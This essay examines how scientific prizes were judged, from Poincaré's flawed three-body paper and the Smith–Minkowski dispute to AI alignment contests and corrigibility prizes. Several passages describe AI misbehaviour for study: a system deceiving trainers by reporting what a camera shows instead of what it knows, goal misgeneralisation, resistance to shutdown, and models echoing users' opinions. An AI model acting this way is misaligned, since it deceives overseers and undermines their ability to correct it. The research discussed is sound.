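The king approved the award on 20 January 1889. Weierstrass was supposed to write a detailed report on Poincaré's paper, but he was ill and never finished it. In July Edvard Phragmén, who was editing the paper for *Acta*, asked about some passages he found obscure. While dealing with these queries, Poincaré found a serious error in a different part of the paper. Rågstedt's *From Order to Chaos* describes the telegram of 30 November in which Poincaré told Mittag-Leffler to stop the presses. Poincaré also asked whether he still deserved the prize.

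### What Poincaré had got wrong

Poincaré had concentrated on a simple case with three bodies. Two circle their common centre of gravity, and the third moves in the same plane but is too light to affect them. Four numbers describe the light body's position and velocity, and a quantity that stays constant reduces these to three, so we can picture each state as a point in a three-dimensional space and each motion as a curve through it. These curves can never cross, because each state has only one future.

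If a motion repeats exactly but is unstable, certain curves approach it over time and together form a surface. Other curves move away from it and form a second surface. Poincaré assumed that these two surfaces joined smoothly into one closed surface. A motion that began inside could then never get out, because it would have to cross one of the curves that make up the surface. He concluded that the light body would always stay within a limited region.

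But the two surfaces can cut through each other. A flat slice across the repeating motion shows what happens then, if we mark each point where a curve passes through the slice. The repeating motion appears on the slice as a single point p, and the two surfaces appear as two lines that meet at p. The rule T takes each mark to the next mark made by the same curve.

Suppose the two lines also meet at another point q. The motion through q belongs to both surfaces, so its next mark, T(q), must lie on both lines too. So must every later mark and every earlier one:

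…, T⁻²(q), T⁻¹(q), q, T(q), T²(q), …

One extra crossing therefore produces infinitely many, and they crowd towards p in both directions. To pass through them all, the lines have to stretch and fold back on themselves more and more tightly. Two motions that start almost together can end up in different folds and then diverge.

Mathematicians now call this chaos, and Poincaré's corrected paper contains the first mathematical description of it. The original paper had claimed that the system was stable. When he rewrote the proof, he considered four forms that a line on the slice could take and excluded all but one, a line that crosses itself, which he had overlooked the first time. Barrow-Green compared the two versions and showed that Poincaré discovered chaos only because he had to correct the mistake.

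Phragmén had asked whether certain infinite series in the paper converged. In the new version Poincaré accepted that they did not, although astronomers could still use them for approximations. He kept the paper's motto, a Latin line about the stars never crossing their appointed bounds.

The jury had still chosen the right winner. In a 1912 passage that Rågstedt quotes, the American astronomer Forest Ray Moulton wrote that very few scientists produce as much new and correct work in a lifetime as the original entry contained. A strict organiser might have objected that Poincaré had not answered the question, which asked for a series giving the bodies' positions at all times. The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found such a series for three bodies by 1912, but it converges too slowly to use and gives little insight into how the bodies behave.

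### Whom the secrecy protected

Mittag-Leffler had already sent out printed copies of the faulty paper, including some to the mathematicians Camille Jordan and Sophus Lie. He recalled them without revealing what was wrong. Only two are known to survive, and one has a note in his handwriting that the whole edition was destroyed.

He also asked Poincaré to pay for the first printing. Poincaré agreed, although it cost just over 3,500 crowns, about 1,000 more than his prize money.

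Mittag-Leffler had some reason to be discreet. The Berlin mathematician Leopold Kronecker, angry at being left off the jury, had attacked the competition since 1885 and was waiting for a chance to criticise the result. Early publicity would have made it harder for Poincaré to work out how much of the paper he could save. He finished the revision in only about five weeks and sent it on 5 January 1890.

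After that, the secrecy helped Mittag-Leffler much more than it helped the prize. In the published introduction, Poincaré thanked Phragmén for helping him discover an important error but did not say what the error was. Anyone who had read one of the early copies could have gone on believing the system was stable, unless they compared the new paper closely with what they remembered of the old one.

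Mittag-Leffler even misled one of his fellow jurors. He told Hermite everything, since Hermite would have heard it from Poincaré, but let Weierstrass think Poincaré was correcting minor details. In February 1890 visitors to Berlin brought rumours of serious errors, and Weierstrass could not answer his colleagues' questions. Mittag-Leffler said he had wanted to spare Weierstrass because he was ill. Weierstrass thought he had a moral duty to publish the history of the error, but his report never appeared, and Barrow-Green suspects this suited Mittag-Leffler.

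The secrecy did not work very well either, because the rumours had reached Berlin within three months. They faded when the volume came out and mathematicians could see how good the new paper was. Mittag-Leffler had the corrected version in January and could have relied on its quality from then on, publishing it with a page explaining the mistake. Nobody held the competition again, despite the concealment.

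### A question with a published answer

The Paris academy's 1883 prize went wrong because its jurors did not know the literature. They had asked for a theory of how whole numbers can be written as sums of five squares. For example, 5 is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 and also 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. If we count different orders separately, and also squares of positive and negative numbers, the first sum gives 80 ways of writing 5 and the second gives 32, for a total of 112. In 1847 Gotthold Eisenstein had published formulas for the number of ways, but without proof and only for numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1.

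Henry Smith, the professor of geometry at Oxford, had published complete formulas for five and seven squares in 1868. He left out the proofs but described the general theory from which the formulas followed. In February 1882 he was surprised to see the academy offering 3,000 francs for the same subject. *Henry Smith and the Arithmetical Theory of Quadratic Forms* (Bennett, 2023) prints the letter in which Smith asked a friend whether he should do anything about it.

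Smith wrote to Hermite, who was on this jury as well. Hermite apologised, advised him to enter the competition with full proofs, and promised to tell the other jurors about Smith's earlier paper. Smith was too ill to climb the stairs to his study, but he submitted his proofs by the deadline of 1 June. They filled 72 printed pages, according to the obituary on MacTutor, whereas his results for five and seven squares had taken one page in 1868.

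The academy therefore had more than three months' warning and could have published a notice directing entrants to Smith's 1868 paper, but Hermite forgot his promise. Smith died in February 1883. In April the jury honoured both him and Hermann Minkowski, an 18-year-old student at Königsberg, in a report that did not mention the paper.

*Hermann Minkowski, Grand Prix de l'Académie à 18 ans* (Bayer-Fluckiger, 2006) quotes the jury's request that each of the two men receive the whole sum, although historians often say that they shared the prize. The jurors had also overlooked Minkowski's use of German, although the rules required French.

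Smith's sister complained to Hermite, who blamed "absolutely involuntary forgetfulness". The French government's gazette then reported that Minkowski had submitted the same paper as Smith, including a mistake in calculation, and that the academy had met in secret and given the prize to Smith alone. On 16 April the academy's president rejected the charges against Minkowski. The president and Jordan, who had written the jury's report, acknowledged Smith's earlier paper for the first time. They pointed out that its proofs had still been missing, but did not admit that the academy had set the question in ignorance.

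The point about the proofs was fair. Smith had left them in his notebooks for fourteen years and died eight months after the deadline, so they might have been lost without the competition. But this was luck, since the academy hadn't known he had any proofs to publish.

Minkowski suffered most from the jurors' ignorance. They had written that it was hard to find an important idea in one paper that was missing from the other, which looked suspicious once people learned that Smith had published his results long before. The similarity has an innocent explanation, because both men were extending the work of Gauss, Eisenstein and Dirichlet. Minkowski also went on to make fundamental contributions to the subject. Still, the suspicion has lasted, and a biography of Smith on the University of St Andrews site records a later apology for the joint award and says that Minkowski seems to have followed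 Smith's published work.

If the jurors had explained in April how each entry went beyond the paper of 1868, they could have answered the charge before anyone made it. One juror's private knowledge was not enough, so an organiser should send any warning about earlier work in writing to the whole jury and publish it for all entrants.

### Fibiger's worm

In 1907 the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger dissected three wild rats and found roundworms and what he took to be tumours in their stomachs. *Cancerogenic parasites in veterinary medicine* describes how he identified the worm as a new species that spends part of its life in cockroaches. In 1913 he reported that rats developed cancer after eating infected cockroaches.

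The Nobel committee for medicine decided in 1926 that none of that year's nominees met the conditions in Alfred Nobel's will. It held the prize over for a year, as its rules allowed, and then gave it to Fibiger. According to *Evolving models of tumor origin and progression*, a review of theories of cancer, he probably mistook damage caused by parasites for tumours, an error the committee did not notice during the extra year.

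The committee had considered a sounder discovery. *Nomination for Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* shows that both evaluations also covered Katsusaburo Yamagiwa, who had produced cancer in rabbits by painting their ears with coal tar. His result has held up, but he died in 1930 without a Nobel Prize.

The Nobel institutions have never taken a prize back. Their page *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1926* still lists Fibiger's award as "for his discovery of the Spiroptera carcinoma", while their summary of his work, *Johannes Fibiger*, qualifies it with later findings. This is a sensible way to treat an honest mistake. Fibiger died in January 1928, weeks after receiving the prize, so taking it back would not have punished anyone responsible for the mistake. The unchanged citation also shows what experts believed at the time.

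An award can affect later decisions even if it is never corrected. *Why so few Nobel Prizes for cancer researchers?* lists the medicine prizes whose citations refer to cancer, and the next after Fibiger's is from 1966. Gizmodo reports that some people blame the Fibiger affair for this gap. The committee may well have become more cautious, but the gap is weak evidence of it. Peyton Rous, one of the 1966 winners, had reported in 1911 that a virus caused tumours in chickens, but for decades many biologists doubted that it had much to do with cancer in mammals.

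### Rules for revising an award

Phragmén succeeded where three famous jurors had failed, although he too had read Poincaré's paper in 1888 without raising concerns. This was probably because he was helping to pick the best entries in 1888, but had to prepare every page for readers in 1889. An organiser can recreate the second task by paying somebody outside the jury to go through the winning entry line by line, and by requiring the winner to answer their queries in writing. With a philosophical essay, this person can check whether the author has described opponents' views correctly, overlooked earlier work or drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow.

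This should happen before the organiser prints anything. The organiser should also publish the entry online and invite objections for about a year. Complaints about priority usually come quickly. Smith's sister wrote to Hermite on the day of the announcement, and within weeks of King Oscar's award the astronomer Hugo Gyldén claimed that he had already published most of Poincaré's results. Mistakes take longer to find. Poincaré discovered his about ten months after the award, and no reasonable period would have been long enough to catch Fibiger's.

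Somebody who did not serve on the jury should decide what to do about an objection. Mittag-Leffler was organiser, juror and editor at once, so every decision about the error also affected his own reputation. The cases suggest different treatment for different problems:

| What comes to light | The award | The money |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake that leaves enough to deserve the prize | Stands, with a published correction | The winner keeps it |
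| An honest mistake that destroys the main claim | Stays on record with a note that the claim failed | The winner keeps what the organiser has paid, but not any part held back |
| Earlier work that the winner did not know about | Stands, with credit to the earlier author | The winner keeps it |
| Plagiarism, invented data or earlier work that the winner concealed | Withdrawn | The winner repays it |
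| A juror's hidden conflict of interest | New jurors compare the best entries again | The organiser pays a second prize if they prefer another entry |
| Experts later prefer a losing entry | Stands | No change |

The last rule matters most for questions that can only be argued about. Scholars now prefer Kant's 1763 essay to Mendelssohn's, but the jurors had defensible reasons for choosing Mendelssohn's. If a change of opinion were enough to overturn an award, no winner could be sure of keeping one, and the organiser would be following intellectual fashion.

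A loser the jury treated unfairly has a stronger claim. Clay's rules let it reconsider a refusal, and an essay prize needs a similar provision. A second prize is usually the simplest remedy, because it doesn't punish a winner who did nothing wrong. The Berlin Academy could have offered one to the entrant Euler thought it had treated unfairly in 1747. The organiser has to act while the person is alive to benefit, which is a good reason to keep the losing entries and the jurors' notes.

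Winners should not have to pay for reporting their own mistakes. Poincaré reported his at once, and it cost him more than his prize money, although Mittag-Leffler had chosen to print the paper while Phragmén still had doubts about it. A less honest or poorer winner facing the same bill might have kept quiet. An organiser can set aside part of the budget for corrections and hold back perhaps a quarter of the prize until the objection period ends. Holding back much more would make winners without a salary wait a year for money they need to continue their work.

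## How alignment prizes have been judged so far

AI alignment prizes are less than a decade old, so most of the winning ideas have not had time to prove right or wrong. But organisers have tried several ways of judging submissions, and entrants and critics have argued publicly about the results.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Mowshowitz and Slepnev, two writers on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research first appears, started the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, provided $5,000. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for new ideas on how to give the right goals to AI systems more intelligent than people. They set no specific question and no length limit. They would judge the entries "subjectively", and Christiano would have the final say. One reader could not tell what kind of writing they wanted,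 and so could not decide whether it was worth entering.

Entrants had to publish their work online, so the judges could usually see who had written it. Entrants could also read one another's work before the deadline, and a commenter pointed out that this rewarded people for waiting. The organisers partly offset this by sending early entrants comments they could use to improve their work.

*Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the organisers received more than 40 entries in two months and tripled the prize money. They gave $5,000 to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and $2,000 each to five other people.

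Garrabrant's entry distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people use it as a target. Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure partly selects for luck. A measure that works in ordinary cases may fail in extreme ones. Raising the measure directly may do nothing for the goal if the two were correlated only because they shared a cause. Finally, someone who knows what is being measured can cheat. A juror could ask whether the four forms were really different and whether anyone had separated them before, though no experiment could show that this was the best entry.

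The judges also gave $2,000 to John Maxwell because they liked some of the philosophical ideas in his proposal, though they wrote that they weren't fans of it overall. Fourier's judges had also rewarded the part they valued and published their doubts about the rest.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2, to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
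| 3, to June 2018 | from 12 people | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4, to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The payments add up to $60,000, although LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the same four sums and gives the total as $50,000.

The second round started an argument about what the prize was for. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a long paper on how a learning system's goals can go wrong. A commenter saw no point in paying for a 67-page paper that had obviously been under way already. The prize's funder replied that he wanted good alignment work to earn money consistently. He said that if he paid only for work that would not otherwise have happened, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had prompted their work.

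He was right that a jury can't judge this well, because jurors can't observe what an author would have done without the prize. But his policy favoured people who already worked on alignment. Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both of MIRI when they first won, each won in three rounds, and Alexander Turner won in two. These three people had a share in eight of the 17 prizes.

Turnout fell from 37 in the second round to 12 in the third, though these figures overstate the decline if some people sent several entries to the second round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) blamed the third round's short deadline and allowed more time for the fourth. Participation kept falling anyway, so they closed the prize in early 2019 (*Announcement*).

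Slepnev thought the prize offered too little money and prestige. Lack of money may explain why few people entered, but not why the number of entries fell. The promised money rose from about $125 per entry in the first round to $1,000 in the fourth, so the average entrant stood to win more. Slepnev also said that running a project that didn't grow wasn't fun.

An entrant suggested a better explanation, that about 30 people might have tried alignment research once, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. Another reader agreed, saying it no longer felt worth submitting anything when the winners would mostly have done the work without the prize.

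The winners' accounts are more mixed. Garrabrant's Goodhart post had been about a fifth finished for months, and he said he probably would not have completed it without the prize. Without the prize, Kosoy probably would have written her winning third-round essay much later or not at all, because she disliked publishing anything without theorems. Turner developed his first winning idea in his spare time while doing research on molecules. For the professionals, the prize seems to have changed what they published more than whether they worked on alignment.

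Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Commenters reminded him repeatedly, and one who later looked for the article couldn't find it.

### Judging by counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded, held a contest on a much narrower problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

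The standard example is a system that guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have information that the diamond is gone, but if its trainers reward answers that look right to them, it may learn to report whatever they would conclude from the camera image.

The center tested proposals by looking for counterexamples, which were ways that training could follow the proposal and still produce a system whose answers only looked right. Jurors can reject a proposal in this way without knowing how to solve the problem. Poisson tried to refute Fresnel's theory similarly with the bright spot, but in that case Arago could check by experiment whether the spot appeared.

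The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them. The center also promised to publish summaries of the proposals with their counterexamples, so that readers could see why each had failed. By its end, the contest had received 197 entries and awarded $274,000 to 32 winners, according to LessWrong.

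Nobody solved the problem, so the jury had to decide how much each failed proposal was worth, and counterexamples are less useful for that. A proposal that survives the jury's counterexamples may be sound, or the jurors may not have thought of the right one. And a jury that accepts any conceivable counterexample will reject proposals that would work in nearly every realistic case.

### A dispute over the judges

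The AI Alignment Awards opened in late 2022 with prizes for work on goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. In a well-known example, researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown.

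The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They wanted to make progress on both problems and to discover future researchers. AI Alignment Awards said its main audience was people who had never worked on alignment.

The senior judges were Richard Ngo of OpenAI; Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge; Nate Soares, who ran MIRI; and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. If there were many entries, students and other junior researchers would screen them first.

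Two machine learning researchers criticised this panel soon after the announcement. The first found only one first-author paper at a leading conference among the four judges. He expected his colleagues to conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but couldn't interest any senior researchers. The second thought the combination of large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look suspicious. Both expected the judges to do a good job but worried about how the contest would look.

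A researcher who had worked on corrigibility for years had a more serious objection. He believed that existing papers, several of them with proofs, had mostly solved the technical problem. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment would take a scientific revolution, wondered how they would treat less radical proposals, and offered to join the panel.

The organisers replied that they had chosen people who understood the two problems. Langosco was the first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was the first author of a founding paper on corrigibility. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a more varied panel would be better, other things being equal, but thought the problems were still too unformed for precise grading.

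They were probably right about the grading, but the choice of jurors matters more when criteria are vague, because the result depends more on who applies them. The reply also didn't address the corrigibility researcher's objection, since someone can know a subject well and still be wrong about which approaches are hopeless.

### What the awards rewarded

The contest received 118 entries. AI Alignment Awards announced seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, along with honourable mentions of $1,000, and published a judge's comment on each of the seven.

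Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralisation. Wentworth wrote that the proposal was not particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. That is a good reason to award a prize if the aim is to find future researchers, but a poor one if it is to find the best answer. The organisers had both aims and had not announced how they would choose between them.

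Maximilian Snyder also won $11,000, for a proof about agents that are supposed not to care whether they are shut down. It uses two conditions that sound reasonable:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

Snyder showed that no agent can always satisfy both without preferring things in a circle. The figures here are an illustration of how this can happen:

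| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

By the first condition, the agent prefers A to B and C to D. By the second, it prefers B to C, because 1 is more than 0 and 10 is more than 9. It also prefers D to A, because 11 is more than 10 and 1 is more than 0. So it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

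A juror can check the result in a few minutes, whatever they think about alignment, but they still have to decide whether it matters. Soares thought it did, because people can now ask anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem which condition they give up.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for two theorems about the same problem and a possible solution. He proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, even if one option became slightly better. His theorems were more general than those in the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, and Soares wrote the published comment on the entry.

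This resembles the Berlin prize of 1747, which Justi won with arguments close to Euler's. Thornley's case is less worrying, because he extended a juror's results and anyone could check his proofs. But an entrant who thought the 2015 paper had framed the problem badly would have had to persuade one of its authors.

The organisers dealt openly with one conflict of interest. Ethan Perez, an adviser to the project, was one of four people named for a winning paper on using language models to write tests for other language models. The organisers divided the $6,000 among the other three. Perez still received the recognition, which many entrants valued more than the money. Everitt, for example, said he did when he won in 2018.

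### Changing the jury's mind

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, held its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 to find mistakes in its own thinking. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on one of two questions. One was how likely someone was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, with AGI meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The other was how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI, if someone developed one by 2070.

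The jurors were Open Philanthropy's own staff and contractors. They gave each essay up to ten points for how far it changed their beliefs, weighted at 67%, and up to ten for how well it clarified the concepts, weighted at 33%.

The main criterion, how much an essay changed a juror's mind, depends heavily on what the juror believed before. Suppose two jurors agree that an argument should halve the odds of catastrophe. The one who starts at 50% should move to 33%, a change of 17 percentage points, while the one who starts at 5% should move to about 2.6%, a change of less than three. The first may feel that the essay changed their mind much more, even though both found the argument equally strong. The panel's estimates of the risk ranged from about 5% to about 50%, and the rules didn't specify how to measure a change.

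An essay that supported the jurors' existing views was at a disadvantage, although it could earn points by making them more confident in those views. This way of judging suits an organisation looking for its own mistakes, but it would be a bad way to find the most accurate essay, because accurate essays sometimes confirm what people already believe.

Open Philanthropy kept the jurors' names secret so that nobody would write for a particular juror, but it published the range of their opinions so entrants knew which views they had to change. But entrants could not check for friendships or rivalries between jurors and contestants, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) required blind grading only for the initial screening, when a juror only checked that an essay was a genuine attempt.

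A critic asked for outside jurors because he thought that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it held strong and unusual views about AI, and that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their mistakes. A staff member shared the worry and admitted that the jurors might miss an excellent point if it came in an unfamiliar style. But the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. Other commenters added that an outside juror might reward arguments that the organisation would ignore.

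The critic answered that an argument Open Philanthropy finds convincing may not be a good argument. He was right, and an organiser who wants to know the truth should take this seriously. But the staff were right about their narrower purpose, because they were in effect hiring advisers, and only the person taking advice can report whether it changed their mind.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six prizes worth a total of $225,000. At least four of the winners argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than many people in the field believed. One of the two first prizes, for instance, went to an essay arguing that investors did not expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years. If they expected either, the essay argued, they would have less reason to save and interest rates should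 rise, but rates were low.

A fairly uniform jury therefore gave most of its prizes to people who disagreed with it. This is some evidence that the jury was fair, although the criteria required it to look for disagreement. It is weaker evidence that the jury could recognise a good argument from outside its usual circles. Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners, which we would expect from the NeurIPS experiments.

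Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a study outside the contest, more than it paid for any of the 135 entries. It called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It disclosed that it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. An organiser who considers only submitted entries may miss the best work on a question.

The contest replaced an earlier one by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that collapsed along with the cryptocurrency company FTX in November 2022. The earlier contest was to include an unusual, direct check on its judging. A panel of superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) would have read some of the most popular entries and looked for any that deserved a prize but hadn't received one.

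### Publishing the jury's criticisms

A 2024 essay competition covered how to automate wisdom and philosophy. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries, only one of them obviously written by a language model. The judges gave four top prizes of $3,000 to $7,000 and ten prizes of $500, having changed the planned amounts to fit their opinion of the entries.

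The organisers published the judges' criticisms of the winners as well as their praise. Rudolf Laine won the top prize for an essay that linked wisdom to amortised optimisation, which means solving problems by applying what was learned from past work. A chess player does this when playing a memorised opening instead of working out each move at the board.

David Manley, one of the judges, doubted that relying on past learning is the essence of wisdom. People who follow an inherited custom rely on past learning whether the custom is useful or harmful, so that reliance can't be what makes some of them wise. He thought that wise people know when to trust a custom, and that knowing this takes the kind of explicit reasoning Laine had contrasted with past learning.

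He told readers to balance Laine's essay with Oscar Delaney's, which argued against making AI systems "wise" at all. Delaney saw wisdom as intuition that people have to take on trust, and preferred systems whose reasoning they could check. His essay won $500 for challenging the premise of the competition, although Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, wanted him to consider whether wisdom had some other feature worth keeping.

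Ruthenis won again, with $6,000 for an attempt to define philosophy and wisdom. Nguyen found the essay full of interesting ideas but poorly argued, and warned people to read it critically. Bradford Saad, a philosopher on the jury, had already seen many of its ideas in writings from the LessWrong community. He suspected that he would otherwise have greatly overestimated its originality.

Saad's remark is a good argument for mixed juries. Philosophers can spot gaps in an argument that the community's members have stopped noticing, but they may mistake the community's common ideas for new ones. The comments also make the verdict easier to accept, because a reader who finds a gap in a winning essay can see that the jury found it too.

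The organisers sent the winners these comments before the announcement and let them revise their essays. The revisions improved the essays, and Laine split his into three parts. But most of the comments concern the versions the jury read, so readers can't fully check the verdict against the published essays. Publishing both versions would have solved this.

Wei Dai, a winner in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, withdrew from the jury because of timing, with no sign of a dispute. AI Impacts announced his withdrawal with the results. Saad stepped aside from judging an essay by someone he had worked with and noted this beside the entry, as Sulzer could have done for Künzli in 1755.

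### Rewarding work after publication

*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a newer kind of prize, which researchers don't have to enter. The fund's manager looks for good existing work and decides what to reward, though anyone can send suggestions. The fund promises at least $200,000 for research in 2026, about half of it in prizes. The announced schedule was $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December.

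Under the manager's published criteria, work should be relevant to people who make decisions about real AI systems and should not noticeably speed up the development of more capable ones. Work is unlikely to win if it is very esoteric theory or if it makes corrigibility look safer than it is.

The same work can win more than once, including in later years. The manager can therefore pay a little for a promising argument now and more later if it still looks good after other people have examined it. This gives the manager some of the benefit of waiting without delaying the author's entire payment.

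A single judge has no colleagues to correct a mistake or outvote a prejudice. This manager has also published a theory of corrigibility, but doesn't require anyone to agree with it. The manager had already set aside a prize for one of the theory's critics. Another critic argued in the comments that corrigible AI would be dangerous because it would obey whoever controlled it. The manager replied that a strong enough case against corrigibility research could also win.

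Before the September awards, the manager had paid $27,000 to six researchers without announcing their names. Other grantmakers urged faster publication, partly because it would attract more applicants. It would also let people judge the decisions, which matters more when one person makes them.

In the annual LessWrong Review, the site's users vote on which older posts have best stood the test of time. A post written in 2023 became eligible at the end of 2024, so voters had at least a year to see whether they still used its ideas. The site then displays about 50 of the chosen posts prominently for a year.

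This judgement is delayed, but it doesn't verify an argument the way two years of scrutiny can verify a proof. An argument that voters still find useful after a year has survived some criticism and probably influenced them, but they may all share the same mistake. An automated comment on the site suggests using prediction markets to guess the results early, so that good posts get attention sooner, but such a market would predict the vote and not whether the post is right.

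Votes in the Review could serve as a second opinion on prizewinners posted on LessWrong. Agreement with the judges would be weak evidence, because many voters knew who had won and belonged to the same community as the judges. Disagreement, where voters ignored a winner or chose a post that had lost, would be more informative. But it could also reflect different criteria, since voters were choosing posts of lasting value, while judges may have been looking for a promising beginner or an essay that changed their minds.

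### How the verdicts have held up

People have mostly accepted the winners as fair choices. Commenters on the results argued about rules and incentives but hardly ever named a losing entry they thought should have won. Nothing like the satire of 1755 has appeared. However, most of these commenters belonged to the same community as the judges, and the machine learning researchers who disliked the awards panel had little reason to read the winning entries.

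It is too early for later experts to have reached a settled judgement, and the signs so far are hard to interpret. By spring 2018 Garrabrant and another researcher had turned his Goodhart post into a more formal paper. Thornley has published his work on shutdown in a philosophy journal. These are good signs, but authors naturally continue with their own ideas. ALTER, a research organisation, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the research agenda in Kosoy's winning essay, but Kosoy worked with ALTER, so this isn't an independent endorsement either.

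The paper by Perez and colleagues has been more influential. It reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back, and many researchers have since studied this behaviour. The judges chose well, but the paper's experiments made their choice easier. Few of the purely conceptual winners have had a comparable test.

Hardly anyone has looked for strong entries among those that lost. The AI Alignment Prize is the best place to start, because entrants had to publish their work and many of the links are still in the comments. The organisers refused to publish a full list of entries, which makes judging mistakes harder to find. They said much of the prize's value lay in drawing attention only to the winners.

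The number of entries is some evidence of whether able people trusted the judges:

| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | about 99 | $60,000 | $606 |
| ELK prize | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $66,000 | $559 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | $225,000 | $1,667 |
| Wisdom and philosophy | 90 | $25,000 | $278 |

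Even the contest that paid least per entry received 90 entries, so money was probably not the only reason people entered. But nearly all of these figures come from contests that ran only once, and people may enter a new contest out of curiosity before they know how its jury behaves. The AI Alignment Prize ran four times under much the same rules, and entries fell by three quarters. Several strong researchers kept entering and winning, which suggests they trusted the judges. Most of those who stopped were beginners, who seem to have doubted their own chances more than the jury's fairness.

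## Designing an alignment prize from these precedents

Like the academies, an alignment jury must judge answers that nobody can check, but it works under conditions the academies didn't face. The field is so small that jurors know many of the entrants, and its experts may never agree with one another. Experiments on AI models become outdated within months, and anyone can have a model write a plausible essay in minutes. These differences determine which older practices an organiser can copy.

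### A small, divided and fast-moving field

*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* describes the number of people working directly on corrigibility as "vanishingly tiny". The same people therefore often serve as both researchers and judges. In September 2026 the fund's manager, Max Harms, awarded $48,000 for existing research. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) lists seven major contributors whom he deliberately passed over in favour of less established people. Organisers of earlier alignment contests had recruited four of the seven (Christiano, Soares, Wentworth and Wei Dai) as judges.

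Harms also refuses to give money to himself, his family or anyone at MIRI, his employer, however good their work is. Outsiders can easily verify a ban like this, and a lone judge has no colleague to take over when a friend enters. But a similar ban would have excluded Garrabrant, who won the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. With several jurors, the one with the conflict can step aside and the entry can stay in.

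Hiding names is getting harder too. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compares how well people and language models can pick a paper's author from a few experts in the same field. People were right 11% of the time and the models 42%. The conference reviewers who volunteered a guess were right far more often than 11%, probably because they guessed only when something looked familiar. With a language model, a juror can now make a fairly good guess even when they don't recognize the author's work. The guess will still be wrong more often than right, so hiding names still has some value.

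Being recognized by reviewers also seems to help authors who already have the most advantages. In 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics began letting authors post drafts online while their papers were under review. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher) found that elite institutions posted drafts more often than others (52% against 36% by 2025), and that reviewers who knew who the authors were gave higher scores to papers from those institutions.

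*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety, so some of the disagreement might disappear if everyone read the same arguments, though a single survey can't show whether it would. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two groups agree enough to sit on one jury.

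Even specialists disagree about what is worth trying. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, found that they disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms. They also disagreed a lot about several areas of theory, particularly about whether progress in them was possible. If an organiser asks jurors how promising a theoretical proposal is, they may disagree about whether progress is possible even when they agree about the argument.

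Experimental work also goes out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined papers that tested language models in applied fields and found that the median paper used models well behind the best available at the time of testing. The gap was about a third as large among papers that dated their tests, so the overall figure may be too high. But fewer than one in five papers did so, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

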